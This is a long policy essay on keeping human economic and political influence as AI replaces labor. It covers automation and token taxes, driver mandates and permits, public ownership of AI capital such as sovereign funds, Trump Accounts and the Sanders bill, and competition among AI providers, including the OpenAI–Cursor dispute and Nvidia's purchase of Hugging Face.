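With K at $100, each firm automates 66.5 percent of its tasks, although 35 percent would be best for all of them. Automation adds about $1.20 per task to each firm's profit, compared with $6.10 if they all automated 35 percent. A tax of $31.50 per automated task, equal to the sales that a firm's nine rivals lose when it automates a task, lowers the share to 35 percent.

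Other popular remedies do less in the model. A tax on profits takes the same proportion of profit however much a firm automates, so the most profitable level of automation doesn't change. A basic income doesn't change it either, because it adds the same amount to sales at every level of automation. Giving workers shares in their company helps somewhat, because they spend part of the profits on the industry's products. Firms can't solve the problem by agreeing to hold back, because each would gain by breaking the agreement and none can see how much the others have automated. A tax authority can check how much each firm has automated by demanding payroll and purchase records. Revenue from a tax on automation could pay for retraining, and the better displaced workers did in their next jobs, the lower that tax would need to be.

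More productive AI makes the problem worse in the model. Each firm automates further because it expects to take customers from its rivals, but they all do the same, so none of them gains any customers.

There are good reasons to doubt the size of the effect. Workers rarely spend half their income on one industry's products, so the assumption fits a whole economy better, but in a whole economy owners also spend and invest their extra profits. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas include some spending by owners in an extension, which reduces the excess automation. If displaced workers move to better-paid jobs, the result reverses, so that firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this is unlikely, because people who lost their jobs in past waves of automation suffered large and lasting losses of income.

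### Paying for the state when wages shrink

Korinek and Lockwood deliberately leave aside whether taxes should steer or slow AI and ask how a government could pay for itself if labor lost its importance. They derive a ceiling on the revenue from taxing labor, as a share of everything the economy produces:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to capital, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling falls as follows.

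| Income going to capital | Most that taxes on labor could raise |
|---|---|
| 40% | 46% of output |
| 70% | 26% |
| 90% | 10% |

American governments now collect total taxes equal to about 25 percent of output. A tax system that depended mainly on labor income would run short of revenue long before that income disappeared.

Korinek and Lockwood expect two stages. They argue that in the first, while people still do most of the consuming, governments should rely more on taxing consumption. A consumption tax would have to be about 37.5 percent to replace all other American taxes. At this stage they would tax AI use only by consumers, because taxing a firm's use of AI would make everything it produces more expensive. Taxes on robots and computing power would discourage investment, so they should mostly wait until the second stage.

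In the second stage, AI systems own most capital and spend much of the output on their own purposes, where a consumption tax can't reach it. The government then has to tax AI capital directly, weighing revenue now against leaving more capital to grow. In the paper's simplest model, the best rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, often put at about 4 percent a year. This assumes that the government can still collect the tax from AI systems, which seems doubtful once people have lost most of their economic power.

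Taxes on AI and on capital also fall on different people. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) considers a government that divides the revenue equally among everyone. In the short run, a tax on AI can reduce inequality more than a tax on capital in general, because ownership of AI is more concentrated.

### The token tax

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that the government might take about 3 percent of the revenue AI companies earn each time someone uses a model. Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez give the most detailed design for such a tax in their paper *Position*, which urges legislators to act while governments still have a reason to look after their people.

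Under their plan, a provider that bills a customer $1 for tokens would owe ten cents if the rate were 10 percent. The country where the customer is located would collect the tax, so Greece or Argentina could raise money from American models, and a provider couldn't avoid the tax by moving its servers. Small AI companies would be exempt, and so would business customers, for the reason Korinek and Lockwood give.

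Checking the number of tokens is hard because only the provider sees everything a model generates, including the hidden reasoning before an answer. A provider could report too few tokens or secretly use a cheaper model. The count for the same sentence also varies by model and language. Irwin and colleagues propose three steps. The company that rents out the computers would first check the provider's count against its own logs. If that failed, the provider would pay a standard amount based on average use for that type of model, as oil companies in Norway have paid tax on standard prices. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model. Only the last step would work at present, because the other two have unsolved technical problems.

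Much of this may be unnecessary. Because the tax is a percentage of the bill, a tax office could start from the provider's receipts, as with any sales tax. Korinek and Lockwood would collect it through existing value-added tax systems. Counting tokens matters more for AI that customers get free or for a flat monthly fee.

A company that runs an open model on its own computers pays no AI provider, so there is no bill to tax. To cover such companies, Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, which would take years to build and would miss smaller models that run on ordinary hardware. The United States might also retaliate against a country that taxed its AI companies, just as it threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services. Irwin and colleagues hope a group of countries as large as the EU could resist this pressure.

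The exemption for business customers is the plan's biggest weakness as a response to disempowerment. The plan would tax a pensioner for asking a chatbot about her medicines but not a bank for replacing its call center with AI. Without the exemption, companies would pay the tax when they replaced workers with AI, but they would also pay it on uses that replace nobody, and they would have more reason to run open models themselves.

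Irwin and his co-authors want legislators to pass the tax soon but, to protect innovation, suggest collecting it only once AI profits become very large. By then the government might no longer depend on its citizens, and it could suspend the tax or spend the money as it liked.

### Three purposes

People who support automation taxes want different things from them, and a tax that serves one purpose may defeat another.

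| Purpose | Whom to tax | What success looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Raise revenue | Consumers of AI services, and owners of AI companies with unusually high profits | Large, steady receipts |
| Slow replacement | Employers, for each task they automate | Receipts that stay small because firms keep workers |
| Keep the state dependent on its people | AI, to the extent that it keeps people in paid work | Most revenue still comes from taxes people pay |

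A finance minister who relies on revenue from an automation tax has a reason to want more automation. Governments have the same conflict over tobacco taxes, which discourage smoking and also pay for public services. A law could reduce the conflict by basing the tax rate on a measure of worker displacement instead of on budget needs, so that the tax fell when workers found other jobs, as Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest.

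Of the purposes of taxing automation, keeping the state dependent on its people is the closest to preserving human influence, but economic models mostly leave it out. For example, Guerreiro and colleagues reject Bill Gates's argument that robots should be taxed to replace the revenue lost when they take jobs, because automation increases total tax revenue in their model. That finding covers only the amount of revenue, and its source also matters. If revenue doubled but came from ten AI companies instead of a hundred million workers, the government would be richer, but it would depend less on workers and so worry less about them.

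One idea from countries with oil is to give the revenue to citizens and then tax them on it, which Todd Moss of the Center for Global Development has promoted as "oil to cash". People who see money leave their own accounts may watch more closely how the government spends it. But the approach does little for their bargaining power, because they would still depend on payments that the government can cut. Taxes that keep people employed protect that power better, but only as long as voters accept the cost. Using the revenue to buy assets such as shares in AI companies raises separate questions about who controls those assets.

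### What governments have done

South Korea came closest to a national robot tax by reducing a tax credit for companies that bought productivity-improving equipment. The credit had been worth 3 to 7 percent of what a company spent, depending on its size, and in 2017 the government announced that it would cut these rates by up to two percentage points. For a large company, the credit on a $90 machine would fall from $2.70 to $0.90, raising the machine's cost by about 2 percent. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of tax proposals, cites a study suggesting that the cut could be a cost-effective way to create jobs. It didn't end automation, as South Korea still has more industrial robots per worker than any other country.

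Cutting a subsidy avoids the need to define a robot, because the tax office already knows which purchases qualify. Defining one is hard, since spreadsheets, dishwashers and self-checkout machines all replace labor. The same survey describes scholars who doubt that governments could define, administer or justify a robot tax. The European Parliament considered one in 2017 and voted against it.

Chicago's tax on leased computing is close to a token tax. It covers software that customers use over the internet, and the city raised the rate to 15 percent for 2026. Businesses pay it too, which Korinek and Lockwood advise against, though an employer can reduce its bill by having staff use the software outside the city.

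Bernie Sanders's staff on the US Senate committee for health and labor proposed a robot tax on large corporations in October 2025. No national legislature appears to have enacted a token tax, and US federal tax law has moved in the opposite direction by making the write-off for equipment permanent.

### Drivers, permits and moratoria

A tax on automation makes it more expensive to replace workers but lets firms decide how many to replace. Lawmakers who want certainty about the number can regulate it directly.

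California's legislature tried to slow the automation of trucking. AB 316, which passed by large majorities in 2023, would have required a trained human safety operator in any self-driving vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds. Before the state could allow trucks with no one on board, it would have had to report on the technology's effects on safety and trucking jobs and give legislators time to respond. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that the state's existing rules were enough, and vetoed a similar one in 2024.

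Requiring a driver in every truck protects drivers' income and also lets them stop deliveries by refusing to work. This gives their union influence over employers and, in a serious strike, over the government. That influence depends on the law requiring a qualified person in the cab. One person might supervise twenty trucks if the law allowed remote operators, and companies could pay much less and replace strikers easily if it allowed untrained attendants.

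Requiring a human driver aboard automated trucks is expensive, because drivers' pay and benefits make up roughly two fifths of the cost of running an American truck, and the company would have to pay for the automated system as well. Few companies would then buy one, so the requirement could in effect ban automated trucks. If driverless trucks turned out to be safer, delaying them would also lead to more deaths.

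Companies can avoid a state's rule by starting in another state. Aurora began commercial driverless runs between Dallas and Houston in spring 2025. Within weeks it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, although Texas didn't require one. The AMERICA DRIVES Act, introduced in Congress the same year, would let driverless trucks cross state lines with no one on board, overriding state laws that require a person.

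Phased permits let a technology spread in steps. For self-driving vehicles, California gives separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial service. Its motor vehicle department can withdraw them, as it did in October 2023 after a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian. In April 2025 the department proposed extending these permits to heavy trucks. But the permits depend on safety, so they stop slowing the replacement of drivers once a company shows that its vehicles are safe.

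Permits could protect workers if lawmakers tied the number of permits to retirements. If 4 percent of a state's truck drivers retired each year, it could license driverless trucks to replace 4 percent of the fleet. No driver would lose a job, and the full switch would take about 25 years, close to the period over which Guerreiro and colleagues would tax robots. The state could auction the permits and collect much of what companies save. Young people who had hoped to become drivers would still lose out, and the drivers' union would shrink each year.

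A moratorium temporarily halts a technology. India's transport minister, Nitin Gadkari, said in 2023 that he would never allow driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. In March 2026 Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers until Congress passed protections for workers, consumers and the environment. The halt would be easy to enforce because data centers are hard to hide, but it would affect AI used for medical research as well as AI that replaces workers, and companies could build abroad instead.

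China has used employment law to slow the replacement of workers by AI. In a case that Beijing's authorities published in December 2025, an arbitration panel ruled that a company couldn't dismiss a worker on the grounds that AI now did his job. Chinese law lets employers end a contract when circumstances change unforeseeably, but adopting AI was the company's own choice. Such a rule costs the state little and covers every industry, but it doesn't help people who are never hired.

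### Slowing AI development itself

The pace of replacement also depends on how fast companies develop more capable systems. Until 2026, the best-known promise to slow down was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in effect since February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

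The change follows the logic of *The AI Layoff Trap*. A developer that pauses alone loses its sales and falls behind rivals that go on creating most of the risk. In the paper's model, an agreement among some of the firms solves only part of the problem. If seven of the ten firms in the earlier example decided together, they would automate 45.5 percent of their tasks instead of 66.5 percent. That is still more than the 35 percent that would be best for all ten, and the other three firms would not cut back at all.

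Calls for a coordinated slowdown in AI development followed within months. The letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July 2026, and Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on September 12. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment.

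Evaluators inside each company could let rivals see whether the others are keeping an agreement, which would remove one of the obstacles that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas identify. Companies would still have an incentive to break the agreement, and agreeing among themselves to slow down may violate antitrust law. Amodei's plan also leaves the pace largely to the companies unless governments take part, so the public would gain time but no say in how fast AI develops. Slowing the development of new models also would not stop employers from replacing people with the models they already have.

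## Broad ownership of AI capital

Taxes on automation are meant to keep income flowing to workers, while broad ownership is meant to make everyone an owner of capital in case income moves to owners instead. People would then gain something when a machine replaces them, and as shareholders they might keep a say over the companies that own the machines.

A share gives its owner income and usually a vote in the company. If enough people own shares, they can also become a political constituency that knows what it owns and votes against politicians who try to take it. A plan can provide income, shareholder votes, or a constituency without the others. Supporters of public ownership mostly focus on income, which protects people's welfare, but shareholder votes and a constituency protect their influence.

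### How much a stake would pay

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A 10 percent public stake would be worth $140 billion at that valuation, or about $410 for each of the roughly 342 million people in the United States. If the public spent 4 percent of the stake each year, each person would get about $16 a year. The first part of the funding round closed in November at $1.25 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*, which would reduce the annual payment to less than $15 per person.

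A basic income of $1,000 a month for every resident would cost $4.1 trillion a year. To fund it from assets that pay out 4 percent a year, the public would need to own about $103 trillion of them, roughly one and a half times the value of all listed American companies at the end of 2025. Dividends therefore can't replace wages now. They might if AI made companies many times more valuable, but the public would have to acquire its shares before that happened.

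A 10 percent stake also gives its owner little control. Mark Zuckerberg owns less than 15 percent of Meta but has about 60 percent of the votes, because most of his shares carry ten votes each. A public fund with ordinary Meta shares would lose any vote in which he opposed it.

### Norway and Alaska

Norway invests its oil income abroad through a sovereign wealth fund (a state-owned investment fund) worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident. The central bank votes the fund's shares, and residents have no individual stake to sell. The fund may hold no more than 10 percent of the votes in a company and usually holds far less. In November 2025 it opposed a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but more than 75 percent of the votes cast supported it.

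Norway's parliament can vote by simple majority to withdraw any amount from the country's sovereign wealth fund. Since 2001 most parties have followed a rule of spending only the fund's expected return, now estimated at 3 percent a year, and the rule has worked because politicians chose to keep it.

A public fund can also make a government dependent on the companies the fund invests in. In November 2025 Norway's parliament suspended the ethical exclusions of its sovereign wealth fund while the government reviewed them, partly because ministers feared that the rules would force the fund to sell the largest American technology companies. A country that paid pensions from AI shares would have a similar reason to be lenient with AI companies.

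Alaska's fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral royalties, has paid residents a dividend every year since 1982. A state corporation controls the investments. The state constitution protects the fund's principal, but legislators can spend its earnings.

In September 1999, Alaska's leaders held an advisory vote on whether the state government could use part of the Permanent Fund's earnings to balance its budget after paying dividends and protecting the fund against inflation. About 83 percent voted no. The dividend that autumn was about $1,770, so a family of four received more than $7,000. The result didn't bind legislators, but they left the earnings out of the general budget for almost two decades.

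After oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for Alaska's 2016 dividend. The state's Supreme Court ruled the next year that residents had no automatic right to the payment, because legislators must approve it annually. A 2018 law let the state draw on the Permanent Fund for public services as well as dividends. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship that year promising full dividends, but legislators have mostly paid much less than the old formula would require. The 2025 dividend was $1,000.

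The dividend created enough public support to delay a raid for a long time, but not to prevent one once the state ran short of money. That support was for the payment, and Alaskans have fought much more over the size of the check than over how the fund votes its shares.

### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Sweden tried to give workers control of large companies. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner, an economist at the trade union confederation LO, proposed that these companies issue new shares worth 20 percent of their profits every year to union-run funds. If a company earned 10 percent a year on its capital, the funds would own most of it in about 35 years.

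The law that passed in 1983 was much weaker. It created five regional funds, which used a tax on profits and a payroll charge to buy shares on the stock market. Each fund had to hold less than 8 percent of a company's votes, so together they could not reach a majority. Business owners still saw the funds as the start of a takeover, and tens of thousands of people marched against them in Stockholm. Even the finance minister, Kjell-Olof Feldt, wrote a rude verse about them during the parliamentary debate, and a photographer captured it.

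Workers received no dividends or individual shares from the funds, and the returns went to the pension system. So few voters had anything to lose when a center-right government won the 1991 election and closed the funds. It put much of the money into research foundations.

Alaskans had a reason to defend their state's fund because it paid them a dividend, even though they didn't control it. Sweden's funds offered unions some control, which threatened the people who already had it, but gave individual workers no reason to defend the funds. The comparison is imperfect, since Alaska's money came from oil under state land and Sweden's from taxing companies. But it suggests that a plan to move votes away from existing owners needs supporters who would personally lose something if the plan ended.

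### Accounts for American children

A July 2025 law created Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children. The government deposits $1,000 for each child born from 2025 to 2028. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump Accounts* (2026) reports that automatic enrollment raised the number of children with accounts to about 70 million, but a parent must still activate each account and claim the $1,000. Jin Huang, who studies such programs, expects each step to lower participation, especially among poorer families.

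The accounts held more than $9 billion by December, according to the White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026). That is about $130 per enrolled child. A $1,000 deposit that grew by 7 percent a year after inflation would reach about $3,400 in 18 years, and withdrawing 4 percent a year would provide about $135 annually. The $3,400 would help someone starting out, but the annual income wouldn't replace a job.

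Under the law, ordinary contributions must go into funds that track a broad index of American companies, such as the S&P 500, rather than a single industry, according to a notice in the Federal Register. A child therefore owns small stakes in Nvidia and Microsoft but none in AI companies that have not listed their shares. Parents choose among approved funds, and the fund managers normally vote the shares.

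In July 2026 the Treasury began accepting large donations of company stock. SpaceX and Musk plan to give two shares to every active Trump Account, according to Revell's *Trump Accounts explained* (2026). Money Talks News' *Billionaires Are Gifting Stock to Children. Is It a Trick or Treat?* says that children get no votes with donated shares and can't sell them for five years or until the end of the year they turn 17, whichever comes first. Such gifts could build political support for the donor, because a family whose child holds SpaceX shares has a small reason to oppose a tax or safety rule that would lower the share price, but the shares give it no power over what SpaceX does.

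Families can't withdraw money until the year the child turns 18. After that, the rules for ordinary retirement accounts apply. The owner can sell the investments and withdraw the money, but she usually pays a tax penalty unless she spends it on something exempt, such as tuition.

### Universal basic capital and the right to sell

Universal basic capital would give everyone a stock of assets rather than the regular payment of a basic income. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that, as intelligent machines create more of the value, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so ownership must broaden. People with their own assets depend less on each year's government budget than people who live on public payments.

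Owning AI shares may not keep people independent for long if they can sell them. In 1992 Russia gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated among managers and a few wealthy buyers. A ban on selling would prevent this but would also stop people from using their assets in an emergency. A compromise would let owners spend the dividends but sell shares only to a public fund, so that sold shares would stay in public hands even if poorer people sold first.

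Individual accounts seem to survive changes of government better than annual payments. Britain gave children born from September 2002 a trust fund of at least £250. A new government ended the scheme for children born after January 2, 2011, but those who already had accounts kept them.

### Government stakes in AI companies

The US government took nearly 10 percent of Intel in August 2025 by converting subsidies into shares. Thubron, in *US government could take a stake in OpenAI*, describes the holding as passive, with no board seats. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so although taxpayers may profit, they gained no influence over Intel.

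A few months earlier, by contrast, the government had received a "golden share" in US Steel when Nippon Steel bought the company. The share pays nothing but lets the president block plant closures and other decisions. In September 2025, US Steel reversed a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after the administration reportedly threatened to use this power. The reversal benefited workers at the plant, although the power belonged to the president rather than to them.

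OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested that leading AI companies each give 5 percent of their shares to a government fund, according to *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026). In April 2026, OpenAI had already proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would give every citizen a stake in AI companies and in other firms that adopt AI. OpenAI calls its ideas "early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). A 5 percent stake in OpenAI at its November valuation would pay about $7 a year per resident. Critics warn that the government would regulate companies whose share prices it wanted to raise.

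Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, goes much further. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax, payable in stock, on AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, published by his office, estimates that a 5 percent dividend would pay everyone more than $1,000 a year. A seven-member commission would vote the shares, and Sanders writes in an op-ed that the government would have equal representation on each company's board.

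With half the votes, the commission could block a decision to replace staff or release a dangerous model, but it could not force a decision without support from other shareholders. The president would nominate its members from names Congress supplied, and the Senate would confirm them. The president might still control them in practice, since Trump has dismissed members of other independent commissions, including the Federal Trade Commission. Citizens could not sell their stakes, but a later Congress could redirect the dividend or sell the shares by passing an ordinary law.

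Companies would pay the tax in new stock and keep their cash and computers, so it would weaken them against foreign rivals less than a cash tax of the same size. They would find it harder to raise money afterwards if investors expected another such tax, and founders might move new ventures abroad. Existing shareholders would almost certainly sue.

In June, Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass under a Republican Congress. Democrats won control of Congress in November, but Sanders would have to reintroduce the bill in 2027, and Trump could veto it. Trump has supported some kind of public stake. According to Tom's Hardware's *Bernie Sanders files bill proposing 50 percent public ownership*, Vice President JD Vance says Trump prefers "pre-distribution", or giving people assets, to giving them cash.

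### Promises by AI companies

*The Windfall Clause* (Cullen O'Keefe et al., 2019) proposes that AI companies commit in advance to donating part of any profits too large to earn without a transformative breakthrough in AI. A company loses little by signing early, when such profits seem remote, and a contract could make the commitment binding.

One illustrative schedule takes 1 percent of a company's profits between 0.1 percent and 1 percent of world output, with rates rising to 20 percent and eventually 50 percent above that. World output is about $120 trillion a year, so a company with $500 billion in profit would donate 1 percent of the $380 billion above the $120 billion threshold. That is $3.8 billion, or less than 50 cents for each person in the world. The clause is insurance against one company earning a large part of the world's income, and it would raise little money before then. It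 also gives the public no shares or votes in the company.

Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it would put 5 percent of its shares into a public benefit fund if its stockholders agreed. The board could add another 2 percent each time the company's value rose by half from a level it has not yet disclosed. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the money could go to nonprofits or directly to specific groups of people. But Anthropic would wholly own the fund, and Delaware law generally prevents a company's subsidiaries from voting its shares. Recipients would have no vote in the company and no right to further payments.

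In November Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed more employee ownership and profit sharing. Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute objected that his plan would not require companies to share wealth from automation with their workers, according to Playtech's *OpenAI ar vrea să influențeze politicile pentru alegerile prezidențiale*. Employee ownership also does not help people whom automated companies never hire.

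| Design | Who votes the shares | May people sell? | Can a government raid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway's fund | Central bank | No | Yes, by a majority in parliament |
| Alaska's fund | State corporation and its managers | No | Earnings yes; principal only with a constitutional amendment |
| Sweden's wage-earner funds | The funds' boards, partly local unions | No | A new government closed them |
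| US children's accounts | Mostly fund managers | From the year the child turns 18 | It would have to change the law and take private accounts |
| Universal basic capital | Depends on the design | Depends on the design | Harder if each person owns the assets |
| US stake in Intel | The government, usually with the board | No | The government already owns it |
| Sanders's bill | Federal commission | No | Yes, by ordinary law |
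| Windfall Clause | Existing shareholders | Nothing to sell | Governments could tax the donations; the company might try to break the contract |
| Anthropic's fund | Probably nobody | Nothing to sell | Anthropic decides who benefits |

### Whether owners keep power

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues that owning capital would not keep humanity in charge. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* describes a future in which people live on income from their ownership of an AI economy to which they contribute almost nothing. He compares them to the English landed aristocracy, which owned the main form of capital when the industrial revolution began but lost its power to the people who ran the new economy.

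In the 1870s about 7,000 people still owned four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Cheap American grain then pushed down rents, the government introduced a heavier tax on inheritances in 1894, and in 1911 the House of Lords lost its power to veto most laws. The landowners' legal title was secure throughout, but they lost their importance to the economy and the state.

Defenders of broad ownership can reply that the aristocrats owned the wrong asset. Land lost value relative to factories, whereas a fund holding shares in AI companies would own what was growing. The families also declined slowly, and some, such as the Grosvenors, who own much of central London, are still very rich. These are good arguments that owners could stay comfortable, but weaker arguments that they would keep control. Shareholders who can't understand what a company does have to rely on its managers, who in Millidge's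 scenario are AI systems. Even today, individual American investors vote only about 30 percent of their shares.

This problem would shrink if AI managers faithfully carried out their owners' wishes. A fund could let each citizen instruct an AI delegate, which would read every proposal and vote according to those instructions. But citizens would still need enough votes to affect the outcome, and they would have to notice if the delegate stopped representing them.

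### Capital after full automation

Rudolf Laine argued at the end of 2024 that money will matter more once AI can do all work, since it could buy any skill directly. A talented person without money would then have little to offer, so today's distribution of wealth could become permanent. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument a year later in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Accumulating machines has historically lowered their return, because there were too few workers to use them. If AI could replace the workers, the return would stay high, and those who saved the most would own an ever larger share of wealth. Trammell and Patel propose a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so that owners can't avoid it by moving.

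Saving affects a public fund in the same way. Suppose the public owns 10 percent of all capital, every owner earns 10 percent a year, and the public spends 4 percent of its wealth each year while other owners spend 1 percent. After 30 years the public's wealth is 5.7 times larger, so a $16 payment has become more than $90. But other owners' wealth is 13.3 times larger, so the public's share of the total, and of the vote, has fallen from 10 to 4.6 percent. Reinvesting more would protect the public's influence, but it would mean smaller payments in the years when people were losing their jobs.

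Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied that Trammell and Patel assume people stay in control and keep their property rights. Kulveit and his co-authors also doubt this assumption, because a state funded by AI profits would depend less on its citizens, and governments have seized property before.

Even governments that needed small savers' labor have found it easy to take their savings. Argentina took over private pension accounts worth more than $20 billion in 2008. Two years later, Hungary told about three million people to move their private pension savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and nearly all complied. Other investors in Hungary kept their shares, and Viktor Orbán's party won the next election.

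Supporters of property rights reply that seizing shares frightens away investors, and that rich shareholders will resist a precedent that threatens them too. But a government can avoid these problems, as Hungary did, by targeting a special kind of account that only ordinary people use. American children's accounts are vulnerable to this because they are a separate legal category. Shares that citizens held in the same form as everyone else would be harder to single out, but citizens could then sell them.

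## Competition policy and dependence on a few AI providers

Shareholders can influence a company by voting, and customers by threatening to leave. The threat works only if customers have other suppliers and can afford to switch. Competition policy, meaning the laws on mergers, monopolies and agreements between rivals, tries to keep the threat credible. It matters more as firms and governments delegate more work, because a tax office that can't function without one company's model has to accept that company's prices and rules.

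### How dependence forms

An AI application, such as a coding assistant, runs on a model, which runs on specialized chips in a cloud company's data centers. At each of these layers, customers can choose from only a few large suppliers.

Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips provided over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power. Chips designed by Google and Amazon provided much of the rest. Many developers write code for CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and would have to rewrite and retest that code to use another company's chips.

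Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud infrastructure. Fewer than 1 percent of customers switched providers each year. Cloud companies charge for moving data out, and their services differ enough that staff must learn new systems after a switch.

Shares of the model market are harder to measure, because counting users, revenue or text processed gives different rankings. Changing models also looks easier, since a program may need only a new model name in its code, but the customer has to check that everything still works. OpenAI is shutting down GPT-5 mini for developers on December 11, 2026, after six months' notice, along with any versions that customers have adapted with their own data. The replacement it recommends costs $1 per million input tokens instead of 25 cents, and $5 per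 million output tokens instead of $2, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). For a company that sends the model a billion tokens a month and gets back 100 million, the monthly bill would rise from $450 to $1,500. Another OpenAI model would cost it only $150, but the company would have to find out before the deadline whether that model was good enough.

Investment ties cloud companies to AI developers. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, which together involved more than $20 billion. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Such a deal gives the cloud company a guaranteed customer as well as shares, and rival clouds lose the chance to compete for that business.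 The staff warned that these arrangements could make it more expensive for developers to switch clouds, reduce other developers' access to computing power, and give cloud companies confidential information about developers they compete with.

The FTC report was a study and did not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Microsoft still owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, but developers can now also get OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud. Some exclusive arrangements have therefore loosened without a regulator's order.

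### OpenAI and Cursor

Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026. Two weeks later OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on November 12 and would not provide its next model, Astra. OpenAI's contract with Cursor allowed it to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated them. The decision could also help Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

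Michael Truell, Cursor's chief executive, replied that his company had trusted OpenAI's platform to be "neutral infrastructure". He said OpenAI's models served only about 5 percent of Cursor's user traffic, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*. Anthropic promised more computing power for its own models in Cursor, so most programmers would have noticed little change. But a company that relied only on OpenAI's models would have had eleven weeks to rebuild its product.

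Cursor also had its own model, built on an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. But it told two US congressional committees that it would consider phasing out Chinese models, according to UA.News' *Cursor considers phasing out Chinese AI models*. Open models reduce dependence on American providers only while governments let companies use them.

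OpenAI extended the deadline and then, on December 2, signed a new agreement that keeps its models in the tool, now called Grok Build, and includes Astra. The companies disclosed neither the price nor details of the new safeguards, according to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* cites TechCrunch for an unconfirmed explanation that SpaceX would like OpenAI to rent its data centers, as Anthropic reportedly does for $1.25 billion a month. A small software company would not have had data centers to offer in such a negotiation.

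No competition authority appears to have intervened in OpenAI's decision to stop supplying models to Cursor. The EU's rules on switching cloud providers did not help, because they protect customers who leave a provider, not those a provider drops (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Anthropic had set a precedent in 2025, when it restricted the coding tool Windsurf's access to its models amid reports that OpenAI might buy Windsurf. It later cut off OpenAI too, according to AI Central's *Access Revoked*.

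### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs the website where developers most often share open models. Nvidia agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, and said that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used it. In late October, Reuters reported that the US Justice Department had asked whether the deal would let Nvidia capture a "fundamental distribution point for AI" (NDTV, *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*).

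Nvidia could gain an advantage without removing anything from the site. It could make models easiest to run on its own chips, list those versions first, or learn from download figures which rival chips were gaining users. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' products and won't require Nvidia's chips. But no court can enforce that promise, so Nvidia could later break it. The department could seek to make it a binding condition of the sale, overseen by an outside monitor.

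The department is also examining whether Nvidia offered larger allocations of scarce AI chips to customers who also bought its networking equipment, according to Mint's *Could Nvidia control how AI models reach developers?*. If it did, that would show how a company can use a shortage at one layer to win customers at another. An inquiry isn't evidence of wrongdoing, and the department may take no action. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

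### What regulators have done so far

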